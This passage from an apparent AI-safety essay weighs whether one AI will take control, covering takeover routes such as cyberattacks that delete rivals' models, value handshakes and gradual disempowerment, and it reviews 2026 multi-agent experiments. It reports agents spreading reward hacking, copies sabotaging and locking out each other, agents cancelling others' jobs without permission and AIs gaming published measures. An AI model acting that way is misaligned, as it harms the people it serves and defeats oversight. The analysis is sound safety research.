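A social drive also needs a way to pick out the beings it applies to. Byrnes thinks humans have innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about whether flies count. The detectors can also miss people, as when slave owners ignored the suffering in front of them, or respond to objects, as when a child worries about a teddy bear's feelings. Byrnes speculates that before about 1000 BC, realistic statues in the Near East seemed alive to adults, who fed them, dressed them and took them to visit other statues.

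Some of these errors are motivated. Someone hurt by a friend's pain can look away, decide that the friend is fine, or come to see the friend as an enemy, just as Pearce's superintelligence could escape other people's pain by switching off its empathy. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering, and thinks part of the answer is that they like to see themselves as compassionate. An AI with strong sympathy but no such pride might therefore learn to ignore the people it was supposed to help.

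For an AI, programmers would have to build the detectors. Byrnes suggests using ordinary software that recognises human faces and voices. The AI would watch a lot of YouTube to develop sympathy and talk to live people to develop a wish for approval. He is inclined to tune the detectors to people and not to animals, and to rely on people's concern for animals to protect them. That would be bad for farmed chickens, whose treatment already depends on human concern.

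The detectors could also fail in ways that human ones rarely do. An AI that responds to faces might care about a weeping cartoon and feel nothing for someone who only sends text messages. Anyone who wanted its help could generate a thousand weeping faces. Emulated people might have no faces, and whether the AI cared about them could depend on a choice a programmer made before any of them existed.

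If programmers keep correcting the detectors by telling the AI which beings count, it may learn to satisfy the labels even where they no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AI's concepts will keep changing while its reactions stay tied to the old ones. Byrnes leans towards continuing the corrections, because human societies already revise their moral reactions this way. Societies have used such revisions to free slaves, but also to take rights away from people who had them.

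## Whether one agent will end up in control

A mistake about whose interests count is far more serious if nobody can overrule the agent that makes it. In a multipolar world, an AI that did not care about emulated people would have to deal with other AIs that might protect them. A singleton has no rival able to resist it, so the same mistake could last as long as the singleton did.

### How a lead could become permanent

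In the usual scenario for a singleton, an AI that is good at AI research helps to build a better AI, which is also better at research, and so on. The project that starts this loop first might get so far ahead that it could disable every rival. Bostrom calls a lead of that size a "decisive strategic advantage".

Whether the loop widens a lead depends on the returns to added intelligence, meaning how much a cleverer AI speeds up the next improvement. A simple model is

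dC/dt = k · C^r

where C is capability, k is a constant and r measures the returns. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, one year behind. The table shows how many times as capable the leader would be, with convenient starting points.

| Returns | Leader's capability after t years | Lead after 2 years | Lead after 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (r = 1/2) | t² | 4 times | 1.2 times |
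| Constant (r = 1) | 2^t | 2 times | 2 times |
| Increasing (r = 2) | 1/(10 − t) | 1.1 times | 11 times |

The ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's grows only when returns increase, but even a constant ratio can be overwhelming if progress is fast enough. If capability doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. A three-month lead makes it about 1.4 times as capable if the doubling time is six months, and about 8,000 times as capable if the doubling time is one week.

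A lead shrinks when rivals learn how the leader got it, whether through researchers who change jobs, published papers, or spies. AI companies take this risk seriously. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

The leader also has to turn its ability into control. A small lead might be enough if attack is much easier than defence, but even a large lead might not be enough if rivals can protect their computers and keep working.

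### Millidge's reasons for expecting many

In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared AI "monotheism", in which one AI ends up in control, with AI "polytheism", in which there are many. He thinks the conditions for one AI to end up in control are quite demanding and leans towards expecting many AIs, though he says it would be foolhardy to be confident.

His main reason is the speed at which AI can improve. Earlier theorists imagined an AI that could think at roughly the speed of a computer chip, billions of steps a second, and so could double its ability in seconds or hours. Today's models need a huge number of chip operations for each thought and produce at most a few thousand word fragments a second. Training a successor takes three to six months, so a project three months ahead might not finish training even one before its rivals reached its current level.

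Millidge also thinks the returns to added intelligence are probably diminishing, because developers have to double training resources for each fixed improvement in prediction. New chips and power stations take months or years to build, however intelligent the AI ordering them is. He accepts that an AI might improve faster by rewriting the ordinary software around it, or by learning continuously without anyone training a new model.

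The leader would then have to use its advantage before the others caught up. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long. A cyberattack would be quicker and could delete rivals' models or plant subtle bugs in them. Millidge thinks defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, but he suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

A singleton could also emerge without a decisive moment, if the largest AI kept growing faster than the rest. Human organisations get harder to coordinate as they grow, but AIs might largely avoid that problem. Millidge responds with an analogy to strategy games like Civilization, where a player with a big empire usually defeats the computer's empires one by one, but human opponents see this coming and unite against the leader.

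Such a coalition has to act in time. Suppose the leader has a power of 10 and three rivals have 6, 5 and 4. It can beat any one of them, but together they have 15. If everyone grows at the same rate, the coalition stays ahead. If the leader doubles every month and the others every two months, the leader catches up when

10 · 2^t = 15 · 2^(t/2)

which is after about 1.2 months. The rivals would have five weeks to notice the threat, agree on a plan and carry it out. Any of them might also prefer a private deal with the leader. Coalitions are therefore a good reason to doubt a slow takeover, but not a fast one.

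Millidge points out that defences which stop a dangerous AI from taking over would also stop a good one from removing dangerous rivals. Someone who fears any singleton has a reason to want a close race, because the winner would have less time to take control, but a close race also tempts everyone to skimp on safety.

### The evidence from 2026

In November 2026, no company had a large lead among released models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both and four other models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI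 second on a different index, with Google close behind. The lead can also depend on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found OpenAI's previous model ahead of its Anthropic rival in mathematics but behind it in software.

These comparisons support Millidge's view, but they leave out unreleased models. A project about to gain a large lead would probably use its best model internally first, so the top projects might look evenly matched to outsiders until quite late.

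The evidence on speed is less favourable to him. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the perplexity of OpenAI's models after pre-training, the stage before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. In an analysis of these figures for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

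This could be the start of a feedback loop, or a one-time gain from a backlog of research. *gw's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. If the gain is one-time, progress would then slow down again. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the measure misses everything models learn after pre-training, and that scores are hard to compare because companies split up text and choose data differently.

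METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence of a loop. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

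Doubling overall progress would require a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that AI progress depends on better methods as well as more computing power, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, labour has to speed up by the square of that:

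2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Each researcher would in effect get ten days for every day that passed outside. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious and leaves open whether AI progress will compound. For it to compound, better AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce better AI. He thinks the assessment strongly supports the first link. The second is less certain, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments.

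When progress is twice as fast, a three-month lead amounts to what used to be six months of progress. But OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have sped up, and if every leading company enters the loop at about the same time, it won't necessarily leave one of them in control. The current evidence makes several powerful AIs more likely than one, at least at first, but it doesn't rule out a company pulling far ahead later if its methods stay secret.

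Companies could also keep leads small on purpose. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Pachocki proposed that each lab commit not to cross certain capability limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Labs that waited at the same limit would have similar capabilities. But if the labs needed an authority strong enough to punish anyone who went ahead, that authority might itself be a singleton, run by people.

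### How many agents could bargain their way into one

A singleton doesn't need a winner. Suppose two equally powerful AIs could fight over resources worth 100, and the fight would destroy 20. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting is worth 40 to each, while splitting the resources peacefully is worth 50. They might go further and jointly build a successor that pursues both their goals:

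U = w · U_A + (1 − w) · U_B

Two AIs could agree to pursue a weighted combination of their goals, with the weight on each goal depending on that AI's bargaining power. Some writers call this a "value handshake". The result would behave like one agent even though neither AI had conquered the other.

The formula can leave the weaker side with nothing. If each AI wants as much as possible of the same resource, a successor with w = 0.6 will give everything to A's goal, because each unit counts for more there. B would refuse this deal without a guaranteed share. The problem disappears if both sides value each extra unit less than the one before. If value rises with the logarithm of resources, for example, the successor gives each goal a share equal to its weight. People might then do very well even with a weight of one thousandth, which would give them about a hundred million of the roughly hundred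 billion galaxies that Bostrom thinks are accessible.

The AIs would also have to trust each other, since either could gain by cheating once the other had disarmed. To reduce this risk, they might inspect each other's code or hand over resources in small steps. But people can't yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and nobody knows whether AIs will be able to. A negotiated merger is therefore possible in principle, but we don't yet know enough to predict that it will happen.

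The AI safety writer plex and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed what kind of union would protect people. Plex's example is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, whose spaceships are run by superintelligent "Minds". Plex counts the many Minds as a kind of singleton because they share enough values that the others would unite to stop one that turned cruel. Without such a union, plex expects Minds that devote fewer resources to people to outcompete the rest. Even if every ship had to carry 100,000 conscious humans, the Minds would look for the way to comply that used the fewest resources.

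Tang hopes that a union can form from the bottom up through symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms become parts of a larger one. For example, the mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria. In Tang's version, each human community would have a local AI steward that cares only about that community, and communities would settle shared problems at the lowest level that can handle them.

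Plex doubts that AIs with such limited aims could survive competition with ones that had no limits. Tang answers with the example of Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase such chemicals out before alternatives were commercially ready, and the deadline made companies develop them. Plex replies that no technology as valuable as AI has ever been held back in this way.

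Mitochondria support plex's view more than Tang's. Cells keep mitochondria because they need the energy. An AI that could run its own power stations wouldn't need people in that way, so any protection for people would have to be part of the bargain. Both plex and Tang want a stable system at the top that prevents very bad things and leaves everyone below it free to live as they like. This system would also be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

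### Whether a million copies are one agent

Companies already run many copies of each model, so the number of agents depends on how one counts the copies. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo expects that even if developers train only one human-level AI, they will copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. He treats the copies as a collective whose members are each generally intelligent and might each have large-scale goals.

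A reader of his essay suggested two tests for whether a group of copies is one agent or several. The first is whether the copies treat each other as players in a game. If one copy randomises its moves so that another can't predict them, there are at least two agents. The second is to imagine cutting every cable between two groups of computers and ask whether both sides would go on pursuing goals.

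The cable test shows whether each side can act alone, but not whether they would ever be opponents. Two halves of a loyal army would pass it and still fight for the same country. The content of the goal matters more for who ends up in control. If every copy wants the world to contain more paperclips, no copy cares which of them makes the paperclips, and a million copies will act much like one agent. If each copy wants a high score for itself, they can come into conflict even though their code is identical.

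Most copies of an AI model today work for different users. Two copies might negotiate the price of a house, one for the buyer and one for the seller. As long as each copy uses its skill to pursue its own client's goals, there are as many agents as clients. But suppose the model has a slight preference of its own, say for deals that increase the use of AI. Each copy could tilt its advice slightly toward such deals, and the effect would add up across millions of clients even if the copies never communicated.

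How much copies diverge would depend on how they learn. A copy that keeps notes about its work can still think much like the original, while one whose weights change every day might develop different aims.

Counting companies is a risky way to judge how widely power is spread. If ten thousand competing firms all rely on two models for their decisions, the economy might contain only two powers. If the copies of each model share a goal and can recognise one another, a bargain between those two powers could quickly produce a singleton.

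### What a singleton could settle for good

A singleton could protect human values better than any other arrangement. It wouldn't have to compete with ruthless rivals, so it could keep spending resources on people indefinitely, and it could stop anyone else from harming them. But a singleton with bad values could permanently exclude them. Whether a singleton would have any reason to respect people it didn't need is a separate question.

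If one agent ends up in control, its initial values must at least allow correction. A world government that holds elections can change whose interests it counts, although nobody outside it can force it to. A machine with a fixed goal would use its power to prevent such changes. Developers who aren't sure what people should value could therefore aim for a singleton that lets people keep working it out, though they would have only one attempt at building it.

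Millidge thinks the main disadvantage of a singleton is that people get only one attempt at aligning it, and engineers almost never get anything difficult right on the first try. In his view, safety researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had needed to design a way to align GPT-4 without ever seeing it. Their successors did reasonably well because they could practise on earlier models.

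An invented calculation shows when several attempts are better than one. Suppose each powerful AI has a 0.3 chance of turning out badly. A lone singleton then goes well with probability 0.7. Now suppose there are ten such AIs, and the others manage to contain a bad one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is

(1 − 0.3 × 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.86

If they contain a bad one only 80% of the time, it falls to

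(1 − 0.3 × 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.54

Having many AIs is safer than having one only if defence works well. Copies of one model would also tend to fail together, which would remove much of the advantage of having many.

### What competition wears away

Containing every rogue AI wouldn't protect people from ordinary competition. An AI that spends part of its income on people has less to invest in growth than one that spends nothing on them. A paperclip maximiser could avoid this disadvantage by making its paperclips later, but an AI that cares about people has to keep feeding them. Millidge also worries that AIs that keep learning from each other may change their values more or less at random, and that most random changes would make them care less about humans.

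Competitive pressure has limits. A tax that every AI had to pay would support people without putting kind AIs at a disadvantage, though someone would have to enforce it. Competition might also ease once all the resources had owners. Millidge thinks that an AI that had long enough to settle a region of space would be very hard to dislodge. It could then be as generous or as cruel as it liked without fear of conquest.

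People might lose their influence well before any of this, in a process researchers call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AIs take over those roles, institutions can neglect people and still prosper. For example, a government that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies would have much less to fear from a general strike.

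In plex's version, people hand over control step by step, without anyone planning it. A manager lets an AI choose suppliers because it chooses better, then lets it set the budget, and competitors have to do the same to keep up. Each step is convenient and looks harmless. Plex thinks the process could take just a few years and could leave people powerless even if no single AI took over.

Tang would respond by continuously measuring what communities want and publishing the results, so that everyone could see when AI systems were acting against those wishes. Plex thinks this would help for a while, but that a capable enough AI would learn to keep the published figures looking good while people's lives got worse. That is a serious problem for any fixed set of measures. Tang's proposal would work better if communities could change the measures and take power away from systems that failed them,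 but they could do this only while they still had some power over those systems.

Ngo thinks that whether a collective of AIs is more dangerous than an equally capable single AI depends mainly on how its members were trained. If the training is the same in both cases, he finds it much less clear which to prefer. Members with different goals might make the group less single-minded, but competition between them could also lead it to behave dangerously, much as competition between companies has made people more dangerous to chimpanzees.

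He adds that a collective may be harder to retrain. When one member tries a new skill, it can get in the others' way, which lowers the group's reward and teaches the member to stop trying. The same could happen to an AI that started checking its decisions with the people they affected. If this slowed its partners and everyone's reward depended on speed, training would teach it to stop checking.

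## Whether groups of AI agents think and behave better than single ones

Ngo could only reason about how a collective of AIs might behave, but in 2026 researchers ran many experiments on real groups of agents. Some bear on the hope that minds become more intelligent by working together, and others on the hope that minds treat each other better in groups. Simply adding agents often made the results worse.

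### Arguments inside a single model

Evans and colleagues suggested that a single model's reasoning can resemble an argument between several people. Much of the evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which examined how DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B worked through 8,262 problems. Both are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their reasoning contained self-directed questions and changes of viewpoint much more often than that of related models without this training, even when the reasoning was equally long.

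This could have been just a style of writing, so the team tested whether it caused better answers. Inside a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature that becomes active when someone in a conversation expresses surprise, as in "Oh!". They amplified it while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target by arithmetic. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player could write

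(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

Amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on 1,024 problems, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

When the team also rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, it began to question and contradict itself. Models that first practised on dialogues learned faster than models that first practised on a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 training steps, the models that started with dialogues had an accuracy of about 38%, compared with about 28% for the others.

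These are good experiments, but they used small models and mostly simple puzzles, and it isn't clear that the social part of the reasoning caused the improvement. Amplifying surprise also made the model check its answers much more often, which doesn't require imagining another speaker. The voices also belong to one network with one reward, so they can't cheat each other or leave, as separate agents could. If anything, the result makes a society of agents less necessary, because a lone superintelligence could get the benefits of debate by arguing with itself.

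### When more agents help

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for collective intelligence on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million members. The researchers' own agents posed as ordinary members and posted 2,158 very hard exam questions. The replies contained a correct answer to 0.19% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that often power Moltbook's agents, got 15.7% right by itself.

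The difference arose mainly because 98.4% of the questions got no reply. Of the 35 that did, four received a correct answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven correctly, but the sample is too small to prove much. The team also posted 103 easy maths problems, with the necessary facts spread across several comments. Agents ignored 93 of the problems, but 11 of their 12 attempts at the rest were correct. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well agents can think together, though it does show that putting two million of them on one website isn't enough to make them try.

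A fairer comparison gives a team and a single agent the same job and the same computing budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The best teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning tasks, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A single agent can refer back to everything it has done, whereas agents in a team have to summarise their work for each other, and the summaries leave things out.

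A group's structure also affected how mistakes spread. By the study's measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in groups whose members worked separately, but 4.4-fold in groups where a central coordinator checked the work. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks, so groups may be most useful for tasks that are still too hard for one agent.

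Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group of 45 agents with a shared forum that searched 15 software projects for security flaws and found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computation and could search more of the code. In the code that both searched, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Still, the group's members built their own tools and specialised, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

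### Copies that think alike

Debate works best when the participants know or notice different things, and copies of one model often don't. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their part of a shared project the same name. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies that debated without guidance often did worse than copies that each checked their own work, although debate helped on one set of hard questions.

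Groups can also fail to use information that only one member has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact in favour of the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other models between 17% and 36%. Groups of people make the same mistake, because discussion tends to dwell on what everyone already knows.

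A small difference between agents can help them coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of a model each chose which resource to request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Copies of a model called Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when they all saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. The different numbers probably helped by giving identical agents a reason to choose differently. They didn't help Haiku's agents, which all made the same choice whatever number they saw.

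### Cheating that spreads

Being in a group can also make agents behave worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty and would fail correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test, so an honest agent had to accept failure or report the fault.

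When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing that a team-mate had cheated and the system had accepted the result. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. But when agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. A fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. The tendency to cheat was mostly held in the agents' working memory, because their weights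 never changed.

Much of this effect doesn't require team-mates. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. So agents may be learning what the system will accept and how to cheat, more than they are imitating team-mates. Team-mates seem to have some extra influence, though. All 84 agents copied a cheat when it was recorded as a team-mate's work, but 72 of 84 copied the same code when it was recorded as their own earlier attempt.

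Honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater present and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after a second warning, 2 did. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so an agent's dispositions can protect it from the influence of others' cheating. The experiments were large but narrow, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

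### Harm that is nobody's job

A team can also behave badly when none of its agents cheats. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. The teams met the business goals better but followed Anthropic's published ethical principles less closely. A single agent that refuses to work on a harmful proposal stops the project, but in the teams' consulting tasks, if one agent refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

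Refusals explained only part of the gap. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and still 2.27 points higher with all refusals excluded.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this task if the program misses it. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 patients, all with sepsis, would cost

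(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents had to sacrifice one of the goals.

A team of one manager and eight coders running Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of the cases 59 percentage points smaller than a single agent running the same model did. In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles that would get many views without spreading misinformation, and the gap between the team and the single agent was only 3 points. Testing a model alone, or even testing a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave on another.

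The coders kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an accident assumes that someone else has called an ambulance. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. Diffusion of responsibility explained the sepsis results much better than the news results. The AI that looked for these behaviours in the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its judgement.

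Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Giving agents a group chat or telling every coder to take responsibility didn't reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of them, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and nearly did so for most models on the news task. The experiments, which used only Claude models, suggest that agents can have decent dispositions that never affect what the team does because nobody is responsible for acting on them.

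### One agent for everyone or one each

In those teams, all the agents worked towards the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but share something scarce. Across 77 scenarios and five models, it compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could talk. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without anyone else losing theirs for good, and the other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

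| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with added roles or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | Beat one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8, but not 16 |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Urgent clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 95% |

The agents failed in fairly ordinary ways. With the computing budget, many did nothing. In groups of four, 66% of agents running Claude Sonnet 5 took some action, but in groups of sixteen only 10% did. At the clinic, agents running Opus 5 often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving someone's routine appointment. Three added rules, including one to insist on a same-day visit, fixed most of this.

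The right remedy depends on what has gone wrong. In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders and often paid before reading a message about what someone wanted. Putting one agent in charge of paying didn't help, but having the software block payment until the agent had read its messages did. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded without any changes, and 73.1% succeeded with the block.

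The comparison favours the single agent, which sees every request at once and doesn't have to negotiate. People might still prefer to have their own agent, because one that serves everyone could sacrifice their job for someone else's. A good group result can also hide bad behaviour. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission, though Opus 5 never did. The runs where this happened usually scored higher.

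Even copies of the same model can come into open conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They locked each other out of accounts and disguised their own programs as someone else's. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, but often only after one copy had shut out the rest. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative, and that they can use force sooner.

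### Company without an upbringing

In most of these experiments, groups did better when someone gave them a clear role or a procedure than when the agents were simply put together. This supports the view that AI societies should be governed through institutions. It is much weaker evidence against the view that minds learn to cooperate by growing up among others, because these agents hadn't grown up that way.

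Developers had trained the agents in the 2026 experiments mostly without other agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate instructions, and predicted that joint training would follow. Unlike Tomasello's early hunters, who needed the same partners day after day, the agents in the experiments usually met for a few hours at most. They couldn't choose their partners, and a bad reputation couldn't follow them into the next run.

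The agents may fail partly because they were trained alone, as that view predicts, but the success of simple remedies counts against this explanation. Three instructions raised the clinic teams from 71% to 95%, which suggests that the agents could already cooperate and mainly needed to know what to do. They might still do badly in situations that nobody has written instructions for.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, come closer to testing the view. They trained small networks to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Agents learned to cooperate when they played half their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to work out what kind of opponent they faced. Agents that trained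 only with another learner ended up betraying each other, as did agents that knew in advance who they were playing.

Agents did learn to cooperate by interacting with others, but only when their partners were varied and unfamiliar. Agents that adapt to their partners can be extorted into accepting an unfair deal. When two agents tried to extort each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This way of reaching cooperation is less encouraging, because neither agent had to care what happened to its partner. Chimpanzees that hunt together show the same skill at cooperating without that care.

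### A direct test

A better experiment would vary only which others, if any, a model learns with. Researchers could take identical copies of a model that has learned from text but had no further training, then train them in four ways, using the same tasks and the same amount of computation.

| Training | What the model deals with |
|---|---|
| Alone | Fixed tasks that don't respond to it |
| With recordings | Records of other agents' dealings, which it can study but not affect |
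| With copies | Other copies of itself |
| With varied partners | People and different AIs, who remember how it treated them and can refuse to work with it again |

The recordings matter because language models already learn from a huge record of human social life. Comparing the second and fourth groups would show whether a model gains anything from taking part.

After training, each model would meet new partners whose help it needed. The researchers would then change the rules, as in the test suggested for Softmax's games, so that partners could no longer help, punish or report the model, and helping them slightly lowered its score. Suppose the model that trained alone helps partners 70% of the time before the change and 30% after it. If the model that trained with varied partners helped 95% of the time before and 30% after, it would have learned to cooperate when cooperating benefited it.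 Rates of 95% and 85% would look much more like care.

The researchers would have to disguise the change of rules, because a model that recognised a test might behave well only because of it. They would also have to repeat each kind of training many times, because a thousand copies of one model share its quirks, and testing them shows little about what that training usually produces. Vaid's 20,111 agents, for example, came from only a handful of models.

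Some of the new partners should be of a kind the model never met in training, since it might have learned to be loyal only to its own group. The researchers should then train every model further on solitary tasks and repeat the test, because developers would probably do such training to make a model more capable. If the advantage of varied partners disappeared, social training would be a weak safeguard. If the models that only studied recordings did as well as the ones with varied partners, the theory would be wrong that models need company, and human writing might teach a model much of what it needs.

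## Whether a mind without equals would still respect weaker ones

The proposed experiment would change the rules so that a model no longer needed its partners. A superintelligence could cause the same change just by growing so capable that people could neither help nor harm it. How it then treated people would depend on why it had treated them well before.

### When cooperation stops paying

One common reason to treat others well is that they can retaliate. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how far that reason goes. Suppose the weaker player cooperates until the stronger one betrays it, and then never cooperates again. The stronger player has reason to keep cooperating if

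d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

T, the temptation, is what the stronger player gets by betraying a partner who is still cooperating. R is the reward it gets in each round when both cooperate, and P is what it gets in each round of the conflict that follows a betrayal. A gain in the next round is worth d times as much to it as the same gain now, where d is less than 1. Betrayal gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later round, so a player who cares enough about the future, with d close enough to 1, won't betray.

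The table shows what happens when T is 5, R is 3, and the weaker player gradually loses the power to retaliate.

| Conflict payoff (P) | Loss in each later round | Weight on the future needed (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | None | No weight is enough |

A superintelligence might be very patient, since it could expect to exist for billions of years. But even with a d of 0.99, it would betray its partner once P passed about 2.98.

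P can exceed 3 if the weaker player owns something worth more than its cooperation. A country that makes everything more efficiently than its neighbour can still gain by trading with it, and people sometimes cite this law of comparative advantage to argue that trade would still protect us. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts the law but points out that it assumes both sides go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Europeans in the Americas could have traded peacefully for ever, but the land was worth more to them than the trade.

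The model leaves out a good deal. It has no third player who might punish a betrayal, and the weaker player never becomes stronger. The stronger player also can't end the game by killing its partner, which would make retaliation an even poorer safeguard. Most importantly, each player counts only its own payoff. Suppose a betrayal gains the stronger player 2 and costs the weaker one 3. If the stronger player counted its partner's losses at two-thirds of its own, it would have no reason to betray even in a single round with no future:

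2/3 × 3 = 2

The amount of care needed to keep a superintelligence from harming people is its gain from the harm divided by the size of the harm. If it would gain almost nothing, a tiny amount of care might be enough.

### Honesty without an audience

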